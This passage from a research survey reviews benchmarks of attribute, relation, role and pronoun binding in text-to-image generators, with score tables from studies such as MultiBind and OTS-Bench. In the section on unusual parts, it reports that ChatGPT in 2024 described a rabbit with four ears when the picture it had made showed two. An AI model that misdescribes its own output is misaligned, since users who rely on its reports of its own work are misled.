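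*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested six proprietary image models from 2024 and 2025: Imagen 3, Imagen 4, Imagen 4 Ultra, Nano Banana, Seedream 3.0 and GPT Image 1. Its software finds each object in the picture, cuts it out and asks a vision-language model a question such as "What color is the bird?" A language model then scores how well the answer fits the prompt. The average score across the six image models falls as prompts name more objects.

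| Attribute | One object | Two objects | More than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Texture | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Shape | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The prompts in the first column name only one object, so the score of 0.37 for shape cannot come from confusing two objects. Either the generators fail to draw the requested shape or the software fails to recognise it. Adding a second object, which makes a mix-up possible, lowers the score by only 0.03 for colour and 0.01 for texture, but by 0.08 for shape.

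People gave much higher scores than the software did. Four raters judged a sample of 500 pictures, and their summary scores for colour were 0.97 for both Imagen 4 Ultra and GPT Image 1, compared with automatic scores of about 0.6. For shape, the raters' scores were 0.81 for Imagen 4 Ultra and 0.85 for GPT Image 1, but only 0.43 for Seedream 3.0.

For individual pictures, the automatic score had a correlation of 0.22 with the human ratings, or 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues did not round the average rating. T2I-CompBench++'s scores had almost no correlation with the ratings of the same pictures (−0.02). Neither table therefore gives success rates, and small differences between models in either table mean little. The finding that colour is easier than shape is more reliable, because the human ratings and both sets of automatic scores support it.

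One possible reason is that most objects can be any colour but only certain shapes. Pramanik and colleagues generated most of their prompts from lists of objects and attributes, which readily produces odd combinations. A pyramid-shaped banana is much harder to recognise than a purple clock.

### Size

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. The study tested 36 generators released between 2022 and 2026 on 1,000 prompts in 42 categories. Overall scores ranged from 0.240 for LlamaGen (2024) to 0.934 for GPT-Image-1.5 (2025). The study also divided the models into three tiers by ability. Size was among the lowest-scoring categories in every tier, including the strongest, alongside pictures of people, counts of several kinds of object and unusual camera angles.

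Their list of lasting weaknesses does not include colour, material, texture or shape. Their sample prompt for shape asks for a triangular kite, a normal shape for a kite, so their shape prompts may have been easier than those in *SANEval*. The sample prompt for material also describes an ordinary object, a glass teapot with a metal handle.

Marjit and colleagues say that models struggle particularly with sizes that contradict experience, which they attribute to reliance on familiar images. *DCR* (2026), which proposes a method for generating rare combinations, gives typical examples, such as a cat larger than a building and a tiny bench on a coin. Size, unlike colour, also has to be shown by comparison, so a picture of a gigantic cat must include something else at the right scale.

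The explanation is plausible, but the scores do not test it. The size category combines ordinary and unusual sizes, and the published sample, a tiny toy robot beside a large cardboard box, is ordinary. Image quality also makes up half of the overall scores, so a model can lose points for a distorted cat even if the cat is the right size.

### Several people in one picture

Attribute binding is hard to test automatically when two objects are of the same kind. The software by Pramanik and colleagues stores attributes under the object's name, so it may merge a red chair and a green chair into one entry. Groups of people are a better test case because face recognition and similar tools can tell one person from another.

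*MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 508 real photographs of two to four people, 1,527 people in all. Each photograph comes with a reference picture of every person in a standard standing pose, a copy of the background without the people, and a prompt averaging 474 words that describes "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on in separate blocks. The generator has to recreate the photograph, taking faces and clothes from the reference pictures, and poses and expressions from the prompt.

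Since the real photograph exists, software can measure who has come to resemble whom. Let S_real[i, j] be the similarity between real people i and j in some trait, and S_gen[i, j] the similarity between generated person i and real person j. The measure is

Δ[i, j] = S_gen[i, j] − S_real[i, j].

The subtraction removes any likeness the people already had. Suppose two brothers' faces have a similarity of 0.30 in the photograph, and the generated version of the first has a similarity of 0.45 to the second. Then Δ is 0.15, which exceeds the threshold of about 0.11 for faces, so the first brother counts as confused with the second. Tian and colleagues set these thresholds to match human labels as closely as possible.

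A generated person matches a real one either by keeping enough of the right person's trait or by taking on too much of someone else's. The patterns of error depend on how these matches fall:

- **Swap:** someone matches the wrong person, and nobody, real or generated, has more than one match.
- **Dominance:** a single real person matches every generated person.
- **Blending:** at least one generated person matches two or more real people.

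In a fourth pattern, drift, a generated person has lost the right trait without taking on anyone else's. Drift is not a binding error.

The table compares GPT-Image-1.5 with three open models from 2025. The "right", "confused" and "drift" columns give percentages of people and add up to 100. The last three columns give percentages of pictures, so they can't be compared with the others. "Appearance" mostly means clothing and hair.

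| Trait and model | Right | Confused | Drift | Swap | Dominance | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance: GPT-Image-1.5 | 94.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Appearance: HunyuanImage-3 | 78.0 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 21.2 |
| Appearance: Qwen-Image-Edit | 48.4 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 8.4 | 24.9 |
| Appearance: OmniGen2 | 57.5 | 34.5 | 8.0 | 18.9 | 12.8 | 23.7 |
| Face: GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
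| Face: HunyuanImage-3 | 38.7 | 15.6 | 45.6 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| Face: Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7 | 36.2 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.7 | 31.5 |
| Face: OmniGen2 | 41.9 | 30.7 | 27.5 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Expression: GPT-Image-1.5 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 13.6 |
| Expression: HunyuanImage-3 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Expression: Qwen-Image-Edit | 68.1 | 29.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 43.4 |
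| Expression: OmniGen2 | 66.9 | 32.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-Image-1.5 gave about 95% of people the right appearance and Nano Banana Pro 95.4%, while Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2 managed only about half. Seedream 4.5, which is proprietary like the first two, got 91.8% of appearances right but only 58.6% of faces, and it blended faces in more than half of its pictures.

Expression is the most relevant trait for instructions in words because the generator has to take it from the prompt. Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2 gave everyone an expression that matched the same real person's in about a fifth of their pictures. Pose also comes from the prompt, but the errors are different. GPT-Image-1.5 got only 60.7% of poses right, but it gave just 1.9% of people someone else's pose. Almost all the rest had a pose that matched nobody in the photograph.

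Some swaps may be errors of position. The software usually pairs generated people with real ones from left to right, so two correctly dressed people who stand in each other's places count as a swap in both face and appearance. OmniGen2's nearly equal swap rates for the two traits (18.2% and 18.9%) would be consistent with whole people changing places. The definition of a swap also includes one-way errors, such as A appearing in B's jacket while B wears a jacket that belongs to no one.

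The face results need more caution than the others. A generated face counts as the right person's if its similarity to the real face is at least 0.09, where 1 is identical. A face that mostly resembles B can therefore pass as a blend of A and B. Scores also depend on which model drew the reference pictures. On a smaller set of photographs, GPT-Image-1.5 got 83.5% of faces right when Nano Banana Pro had drawn the references and 73.5% when it had drawn them itself, though the broad ranking of the models stayed the same.

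*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares newer generators, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0, so the rates in *MultiBind* describe the previous generation. The earlier GenEval scores for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 suggest that newer models still make errors with two colours.

### Ordinary and unusual pairings

If generators default to what is usual, they should do worse on unusual pairings than on ordinary ones. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, found lower scores for unusual scenes in every generator they tested, including GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0. Gemini 3 Pro generated scenarios from textbook principles, and the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept 1,092. Each scenario has an ordinary version and a version that changes a law of nature and describes the visible result.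 SANA 1.5, an open model from 2025, scored 0.82 on the ordinary versions and 0.35 on the altered ones. The scores of the best proprietary models fell much less.

These prompts require more than binding, since the generator has to draw a whole scene that obeys a strange rule. In a separate experiment that isolates the pairing better, Lei and colleagues asked only for combinations of concepts that rarely occur together, and performance again fell in every model. Some of these concepts may also be harder to draw on their own, which could explain part of the drop.

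When Lei and colleagues replaced a common noun with a description of the same thing, scores on unusual scenes improved. The models could evidently draw more of these scenes than they had at first, and the familiar noun seems to have made them more likely to draw the familiar picture.

Learned associations alone cannot explain all attribute errors. DALL-E 2 drew no golden fish until the prompt included the word "gold", so its associations with fish were not enough to produce one. Rassin and colleagues had also chosen properties that suited both objects. Their results fit a mixed account, in which the model represents the assignment weakly and then gives the property to another object that could plausibly have it.

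Habit is unlikely to explain many errors on the photographs in *MultiBind*, because general knowledge gives little guidance about which of two strangers wears the green jacket. Qwen-Image-Edit confused the appearance of 37.5% of people, which therefore points to lost assignments, while GPT-Image-1.5 confused only 4.7%. For the stronger models, habit may now cause more of the remaining attribute errors than lost assignments do. That comparison is tentative, because Lei and colleagues and Tian and colleagues used different prompts and judges.

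## Relations and roles: who does what to whom, and where

In English, a colour word usually comes directly before its noun, so a model that only links neighbouring words will bind most colours correctly. This shortcut doesn't work for relations. Chasing has two roles, chaser and chased, and in "a dog chasing a cat" the verb is between two animals, either of which could fill either role. Only word order distinguishes this prompt from "a cat chasing a dog". Word order alone is not enough either, because in "a cat chased by a dog" the cat comes first but the dog is still the chaser.

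A relation also has no region of its own in the picture. "Brown" belongs inside the outline of the dog, so SynGen can push the attention map of "brown" towards that of "dog". Chasing is visible in the positions, directions and postures of both animals, so the attention map of "chasing" has no single target. Symmetric relations are easier, because if a cup is near a bowl, the bowl is also near the cup.

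Networks can learn to turn a relation word into positions. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces how this happens in the type of network behind many recent generators. Certain attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, pass information from the relation word to the image. For "above", one of these heads produces a smooth vertical gradient over the grid of image patches, strongest at the top. Later heads use the gradient as a position label to place an object. Correct binding depends on the label reaching the object that belongs on top and not the one underneath.

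### Early tests on DALL-E

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 15 relations. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as pushing, kicking and helping. For each relation, they made five prompts by pairing objects and agents largely at random, and they generated 18 pictures per prompt. Then 169 people selected the pictures that matched the prompts. Average agreement between pictures and prompts was 22.2% overall, 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for those with an agent.

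These figures include errors other than role reversal. Touching had the highest agreement of any relation, at 42%, but agreement was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". A monkey touching an iguana looks much like an iguana touching a monkey, so reversed roles can hardly explain the low score. DALL-E 2 must often have failed in some other way, such as leaving out an animal or showing the two apart.

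Conwell and Ullman also found that DALL-E 2 could easily draw "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". They concluded that the model had probably seen many spoons in cups and had not learned what "in" and "on" mean. The example is suggestive, but the prompts aren't a minimal pair because they differ in preposition as well as in the order of the nouns.

Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) followed up with DALL-E 3 in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, which used 178 raters across all its experiments. For seven physical relations, tested with 35 prompts, agreement was 45%, a large improvement on the earlier 16.9%, although the two sets of prompts used somewhat different objects. Agreement was higher for prompts whose parts, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon", appear more often in books (correlation 0.43).

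Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tested reversal directly. They took 30 prompts, such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit", and exchanged the two participants in each. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the reversed prompts, with large drops for "on", "in" and "chasing" but almost none for "near" and "touching". The symmetric relations serve as a control, because reversing them changes the words' order but not the scene. Word order did no harm by itself, so the difficulty lay in drawing the new scene. (Agreement barely changed for "helping" either, which is not symmetric, but people may accept many different pictures as showing help.)

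Reversed scenes are often improbable, but improbability in general explained little. Fu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as text, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement. DALL-E 3 also had trouble with an ordinary reversal. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), it drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 pictures but did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog". The failed pictures showed either no chase or the wrong animal in pursuit.

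The same study fine-tuned an older generator, SDXL, on equal numbers of pictures of mice chasing cats and cats chasing mice. For the prompt "a mouse chasing a cat", pictures with a missing animal fell from 12 to 4, while pictures with reversed roles rose from 2 to 6. The numbers are small, but they show how binding errors can become visible when a model leaves out fewer objects.

### Familiar scenes and typical roles

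Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, it drew the astronaut on the horse again. A common explanation is that the model defaults to the more familiar scene. Lovering and Pavlick (2023) could test this in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* because the model's training captions are public. They extracted triples of subject, verb and object from the captions, chose about 769, and generated one picture for each. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

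A single regression then related the ratings to how often the captions contained the requested triple, how often they contained its reversal, and how often each word filled each role in other triples. These counts were on a logarithmic scale, so each effect below is the change in rating for a roughly tenfold increase in a count.

| Requested triple | Effect of its own count | Effect of the reversal's count |
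|---|---|---|
| Reversal never seen in training | +0.31 | not applicable |
| Never seen in training itself | not applicable | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Both seen, request is the more common order | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both seen, request is the less common order | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Familiarity with the requested scene clearly helps. The evidence that familiarity with the reversed scene hurts is weakest for rare or unseen requests, which are the cases where the common explanation most relies on it. For triples the model had never seen, the usual role of each word predicted ratings better than familiarity with the reversed scene did. Ratings fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the prompt's subject appeared elsewhere as an object. On this account, "a ball chasing a dog" fails mainly because balls rarely appear as the one acting, and much less because scenes of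 dogs chasing balls are common.

The study's abstract nevertheless presents the horse and the astronaut as one scene displacing the other. In a later summary, Lovering and Pavlick are more careful and find no strong evidence that the horse prompt fails because the astronaut prompt is common. They add that newer training methods, which give models direct feedback on such errors, have apparently helped, but they expect milder forms of the problem to persist.

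*Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025) attributes more of the failure to the familiar scene. Models that cannot draw a mouse chasing a cat can draw a mouse chasing a boy. Mice are unusual chasers in both prompts, so the mouse's typical role cannot fully explain the failure. Only the first prompt has a very common reversal, a cat chasing a mouse.

The paper's method, ReBind, uses a language model to split a rare scene, such as a mouse chasing a cat, into easier ones. Active scenes keep the chaser and change the target (a mouse chasing a boy), while passive scenes keep the target and change the chaser (a girl chasing a cat). After fine-tuning on such scenes, the generator reversed roles significantly less often, and people preferred ReBind's pictures to those of competing methods more than 78% of the time.

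A preference rate doesn't measure accuracy, and the fine-tuning result doesn't settle which explanation is right. Fine-tuning on these scenes teaches the model that mice can chase and cats can flee, which should help whether the main obstacle is the familiar picture of a cat chasing a mouse or each animal's usual role. In either case, the model could use what it learned from separate scenes to fill both roles in a relation, which requires more than copying a scene it has seen.

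Participants with no typical roles would make a cleaner test. *ROLECUE* (2026) uses this design for vision-language models. Its 192 images show a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt. One carries, chases, feeds or photographs the other, and each action also appears with the roles swapped. General knowledge gives no reason to expect the person in red to do the chasing, so a model has to use the image to answer correctly.

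### The order in which a prompt mentions things

Role errors can also follow a simpler pattern, based on the order in which the prompt mentions things rather than the scene it describes. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that generators tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. Its benchmark, OTS-Bench, has 4,300 cases in four parts, built from 138 entities (people, animals and objects) and 172 actions and states.

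| Part | Cases | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture, neutral prompt | 1,700 | "a cat is standing and a dog is standing" | Each animal is on the left about half the time |
| New picture, real-world convention | 400 | the digits 3 and 9 on a clock face | 9 is on the left |
| Edit, actor unspecified | 1,100 | "one animal is sleeping" | Each animal is chosen about half the time |
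| Edit, actors specified | 1,100 | "dog is sleeping and cat is jumping" | The dog sleeps and the cat jumps |

The edits start from an existing picture with two clearly separated subjects, such as a cat on the left and a dog on the right. For the two parts without a single right answer, Zhang and colleagues calculate a homogenization score:

H = 100 × |N_L − N_R| / (N_L + N_R).

For new pictures, N_L is the number with the first-mentioned thing on the left, and N_R is the number with it on the right. For edits, N_L is the number of pictures in which the left subject performs the action, and N_R is the number in which the right subject does. H is 0 for an even split and 100 if the model always chooses the same side. If the first-mentioned thing is on the left in 90% of pictures, H is 80.

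The other two parts have right answers, so the score is accuracy:

Accuracy = N_correct / (N_correct + N_wrong).

Both formulas leave out pictures in which something is missing or the result is unclear. Each accuracy case is a pair of prompts that differ only in mention order. The aligned prompt follows the left-to-right order of the correct layout or the existing picture, and the reversed prompt follows the opposite order. An automatic judge, which agreed well with people, scored nine models. DALL-E 3 has no editing scores.

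| Model | H, new pictures | H, edits | Convention: aligned | Convention: reversed | Edit: aligned | Edit: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 52.6 | 55.8 | 83.3 | 23.6 | 73.5 | 62.2 |
| SD3.5 | 84.2 | 38.4 | 84.8 | 21.1 | 79.5 | 71.8 |
| FLUX-dev | 88.8 | 42.6 | 79.8 | 24.7 | 84.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 28.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | – | 87.7 | 18.2 | – | – |
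| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 90.2 | 21.7 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| Kling-v2 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 93.6 | 14.1 | 81.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 35.4 | 79.5 | 15.3 | 94.4 | 79.6 |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 51.8 | 93.2 | 17.6 | 96.3 | 91.9 |

The habit probably comes from training data. Zhang and colleagues examined 23,020 captioned images of two things side by side from one large web collection, and the first-mentioned thing was on the left in 89.2% of them. In a second collection the figure was 87.2%. By the formula above, 89.2% corresponds to an H of 78.4. Six of the nine models score higher, so they seem to exaggerate the pattern, although the captions and the test prompts describe different mixtures of things.

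Zhang and colleagues also found when mention order takes effect. They selected 500 cases in which FLUX-dev had followed mention order, then swapped the two names in the prompt partway through denoising. About a quarter of the pictures followed the new order when the swap came at the first step, but only about 2% did when it came at the fifth. This is direct evidence that the earliest steps settle the layout, at least for left and right in this model.

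The timing suggests that hiding the names until the layout exists could fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues started FLUX-dev on a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" at the second step. H fell from 85–90 to 16–22.

### Why only the editing test measures binding

The largest drops in the table are for conventions. Reversing the mention order lowers GPT-Image's score from 79.5% to 15.3% and Nano Banana's from 93.2% to 17.6%. But a prompt that mentions the digits 3 and 9 on a clock face does not assign either digit to a side, so the correct layout comes from knowledge about clocks. A clock with 3 on the left still fails to match the prompt, because a standard clock face implies the positions. However, the model's error is failing to use a fact that the user expected it to have, rather than losing an assignment between words.

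The scores suggest that the models hardly used such facts. Suppose a model applies the convention in a share k of its pictures and otherwise puts the first-mentioned thing on the left with probability q. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)q on aligned prompts and k + (1 − k)(1 − q) on reversed ones, which sum to 1 + k. For Midjourney v7 the sum is 111.9%, so k is about 12%, the highest of the nine models. For GPT-Image it is 94.8%, which shows no sign of the convention. High scores on aligned prompts and low scores on reversed ones therefore both reflect the tendency to put the first-mentioned thing on the left.

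The homogenization scores do not measure binding errors either. A picture of a cat to the left of a dog matches the prompt "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", and so does the opposite arrangement. Because the prompt doesn't specify positions, a model's habit of favoring one arrangement shows only as a lack of variety across many pictures.

The editing test is different because the prompt states who does what. If the dog should sleep and the cat should jump, both versions of the prompt assign the actions the same way, so a jumping dog beside a sleeping cat is wrong under either. Some prompts also specify who acts on whom, such as a teacher pointing at a student. When the order is reversed, GPT-Image's accuracy falls from 94.4% to 79.6%, and Nano Banana's falls from 96.3% to 91.9%.

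Even these error rates omit some binding errors, because an edit counts as wrong only if the actions or roles have been swapped. If both animals are shown asleep when only one should be, the property has leaked, but the picture would probably count as invalid and be excluded from the score.

An attempt to fix the problem supports treating the two kinds of test separately. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image on 2,000 captioned images and their mirror images, so that each caption appeared with both layouts. The homogenization score for new pictures fell from 88.8 to 47.4 for FLUX-dev and from 91.6 to 50.8 for Qwen-Image. Accuracy on reversed conventions roughly doubled, to 49.3% and 57.7%, which suggests that the models had already learned some conventions but mention order had overridden them.

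The effect of order on edits did not shrink. FLUX-dev scored 7.5 points lower on reversed prompts than on aligned ones both before and after fine-tuning, while Qwen-Image's gap grew from 9.3 to 10.4 points. Weakening the layout bias, at least by this method, did not make the models better at assigning stated actions to the right subjects.

### Left from whose point of view

Current generators can handle many stated relations when the direction is the viewer's own. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, collected prompts that are difficult for the best image models, and they listed one still life as an example of a task that is too easy. It names ten things in ten colours and eight relations between them, such as a red cup to the left of a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. GPT-Image-2 got it right in their trial, although Seedream failed. (The prompt also asks for exactly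 eight objects, so no picture could satisfy all of it.)

Directions are much harder to follow when they depend on which way something is facing. One prompt describes a man facing the viewer with a spoon in his right hand and chopsticks in his left. A generator drew the chopsticks on the left of the picture, which put them in his right hand. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test with 1,200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair describe the same layout, one from the viewer's position and the other from the position of an object or person in the scene.

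All 22 models tested did worse with the second kind of description. GPT-Image-2 fell from 68.2% to 38.2%, and Seedream 5.0, which scored highest on these harder descriptions, fell from 64.1% to 44.3%. A picture counted as correct only if both placement and facing direction were right. Facing direction caused many failures with both kinds of description, but the drop in scores came mainly from placement errors.

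When the object's left was also the viewer's left, the models placed the target correctly in 60.6% of cases on average, close to the 66.0% for the matching viewer-based prompts. They did so in 18.8% of cases when the object's left was the viewer's right, compared with 68.5% for the matching viewer-based prompts. In these reversed cases, 74.1% of the pictures in which software could locate every object had the target on the side that the word names from the viewer's position.

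The prompt specifies whose left, so it has one correct reading, and the picture is wrong. The chopsticks case is a swap, because both utensils are present and each is in the wrong hand. In many other cases the model places the right objects beside each other and errs only in converting the direction to the viewer's perspective. "To the left of the man" alone would be ambiguous, and a user could not fairly call the viewer's left an error.

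Vision-language models can also be unreliable about left and right. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) tested them with photographs in which two objects had swapped places, and with questions that reversed the objects' roles while the photograph stayed the same. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, an older model, answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 78.3% of the pairs with swapped objects and 81.0% of those with reversed questions. On simple computer-generated scenes, five models made no mistakes of either kind.

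## Possessives, pronouns and attached phrases

A prompt that puts a spoon in a man's right hand specifies whose hand it is as well as which one. English has several ways to link a thing to its owner, and each requires something different from an image generator.

Ownership, as in "the girl's dog", is mostly invisible. A picture can show a girl beside a dog, but nothing in it makes the dog hers. The possessive matters only when it picks out one thing among several. For "the girl's dog is brown and the boy's dog is black", the generator has to find the brown dog's owner and then draw the two close enough together for a viewer to see the connection. (Ownership matters more when the output is an action, since a software agent can delete the wrong person's file.)

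Possessives that link a part to its whole, such as "the rabbit's ears", are easier to check because the part has to be on the right body. But almost every picture of a rabbit includes ears, so an ordinary prompt doesn't test binding. A useful test needs a part that is unusual for its owner, such as human ears on a rabbit.

The model first has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Gender and species show that "its" refers to the raven in "a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth", but "her" in "a woman carrying a girl with a key in her mouth" could refer to either the woman or the girl.

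Nested possessives contain two links. "The girl's brother's hat" links the hat to the brother and the brother to the girl, so the hat should be on the brother, and the girl need not appear. A model that skips a link would put the hat on her. "The teacher's student's hat" and "the student's teacher's hat" form a minimal pair because they differ only in word order.

Finally, a phrase beginning with "with" can often attach to more than one part of a sentence. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. Both readings are correct, so a picture that gives the telescope to either child does not contain a binding error.

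### Few direct tests

Possessive binding is the least measured kind of binding. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides prompt content into 27 categories, including facial expression, hand actions, containment and negation, but not possession. *T2I-CompBench++* has no category for it either. *MultiBind* measures whether clothing moves from one person to another, but its prompts describe each person in a separate block, so they barely test possessive grammar.

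*Predicated Diffusion* (2023), which proposes a way to steer image generators, includes an experiment on "possession". The experiment has only ten prompts, and they use verbs instead of possessives. Each prompt describes someone doing something with an object, and human raters judged whether the picture showed it. A picture that lacked either the person or the object automatically counted as a possession failure, so the score mixes omissions with binding errors.

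*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) provides a more direct test for models that produce text. A multimodal language model plays a speaker in a scene, is told who owns an object, and has to choose the right sentence about it. Words whose correct use depends on who is speaking were harder than ordinary vocabulary for people, and even more so for the models. The task measures word choice, not whether a model can draw what a possessive describes, so the evidence for images is indirect.

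### Pronouns

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical constructions, including passives, negation and pronouns. They used five sets of one or two prompts for each construction, with four pictures per prompt. The score was the share of pictures that matched their prompts.

The pronoun sets contrasted "him" with "himself" or "her" with "herself". Scores ranged from 0% for "the man paints a picture of him/himself" to 75% for "the boy looks at a picture of him/himself", with an average of 40%. Many pictures failed because they didn't show what the man was painting, not because they showed the wrong person. The prompts are also somewhat ambiguous, since many English speakers allow "him" in "the boy looks at a picture of him" to mean the boy. More tellingly, the pictures for "him" and "himself" in the painting prompts were so similar that a viewer could not tell which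 prompt had produced them.

Newer models do much better on pronouns in general. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each pronoun in a prompt referred to the right thing in the picture. The table gives the percentage of pronouns it judged correct for English prompts.

| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| BAGEL | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | 76.3 | 82.9 |
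| Seedream 4.5 | 90.1 | 97.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 94.5 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 97.8 | 95.2 |

GPT-4o-1.5 is apparently the benchmark's name for GPT-Image-1.5. The best models seem to handle most pronouns in prompts like these, but their ranking means little. The published percentages for short prompts are consistent with a set of about 68 pronouns with four pictures each, so a difference of three percentage points would be about eight pictures. Across all grammar questions, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human raters only 84% of the time.

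The scores also don't separate easy pronouns from hard ones. If a prompt mentions one girl and nobody else, "her" can only refer to that girl, so a model can pass without choosing between candidates.

### Unusual parts

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has tested image generators on the same prompts several times. Ten of the prompts, mostly about unusual body parts and object parts, come from his October 2022 tests of DALL-E 2, and seven come from tests Gary Marcus published a month earlier. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave all 17 to ChatGPT-4o in November 2024. He generally allowed three attempts per prompt and described what was wrong after each failure. By the time Davis (2025) repeated the tests in July 2025, OpenAI had replaced the image generator behind ChatGPT.

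These are the prompts that most directly test whether a part, or a property of a part, ends up on the right whole:

| Prompt | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with human ears | Failed | Right on second attempt |
| Cat with human hands | Right on second attempt, arguably first | Right on first |
| Gold airplane with purple wings | Close on first, arguably right on third | Right on first |
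| White bicycle with green wheels | Failed | Right on first |
| Table with glass top and wooden legs | Right on first | Right on first |
| Airplane with eagle's wings | Failed | Failed |

Across all 17 prompts, failures fell from 11 to 4. According to Davis's log, 11 prompts succeeded on the first attempt in 2025 and two more succeeded after correction. He was the only judge and saw one picture per attempt, so the counts are rough, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

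Leakage can occur within a single object. In 2024 the bicycle's wheels came out green, but so did its seat and handlebars, and two corrections did not remove the extra green. The word "with" can be ambiguous even in a short prompt. For "a cat with human hands", ChatGPT's first picture in 2024 had a human behind the cat, which Davis considered arguably correct because the phrase can also describe a cat in someone's hands.

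Only one of the four prompts that still failed in 2025 concerns assigning parts to objects. ChatGPT drew the airplane with both eagle's wings and ordinary wings. When Davis asked for eagle's wings "instead of airplane wings", the next picture also replaced the tail stabilizers. After another correction, both kinds of wing were back. The eagle's wings were on the right object throughout, but the model did not remove the parts that airplanes usually have. The other three failures involved a cup full of holes that still held coffee, a broken bicycle chain and a missing pedal, which are problems with physics and mechanics rather than binding.

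In 2024, ChatGPT also described the pictures it generated, sometimes falsely. After Davis pointed out that a rabbit had two ears instead of four, ChatGPT generated another picture and described four long ears, but the rabbit still had two. By July 2025, ChatGPT no longer included these descriptions.

### Five prompts from a public bet

In June 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten made a bet about five prompts that image generators of the time could not draw. A model would get ten tries at each prompt, and it would have to produce at least one perfect picture for three of the five. The prompts make good worked examples because they combine pronouns, body parts and phrases with more than one possible attachment. Leaving out the art styles and some of the settings, they are:

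- "a woman … with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth"
- "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail"
- "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
- "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick"
- "a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball"

| Phrase | Belongs to | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "her shoulder" | The woman | She is the only woman in the prompt |
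| "with a raven" | The woman | The raven is on her shoulder |
| "its mouth" | The raven | "Its" does not fit the woman |
| "with a key" | The raven | The key is in the raven's mouth |
| "its tail" | The llama | Children have no tails |
| "with a bell" | The llama | The bell is on the llama's tail |
| "wearing a top hat" | The cat, or possibly the man | Nothing, though the cat is nearer |
| "wearing lipstick" | The fox, or possibly the astronaut | Nothing, though the fox is nearer |
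| "holding a red basketball" | The farmer | A cathedral cannot hold a ball |

The first two prompts contain all three pronouns, and each pronoun marks a body part. They make these prompts less ambiguous, because whoever has the shoulder also has the raven. The other three prompts have no pronouns or possessives. A rule that attaches each phrase to the nearest noun gives the intended reading for the cat and the fox, but would attach the basketball to the cathedral.

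Surge AI, a data-labelling company, tried the five prompts on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024, with five people rating each picture. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, with nine correct pictures for the cat and two for the farmer. It produced no correct pictures for the raven or the llama. Midjourney failed all five prompts. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are only of historical interest.

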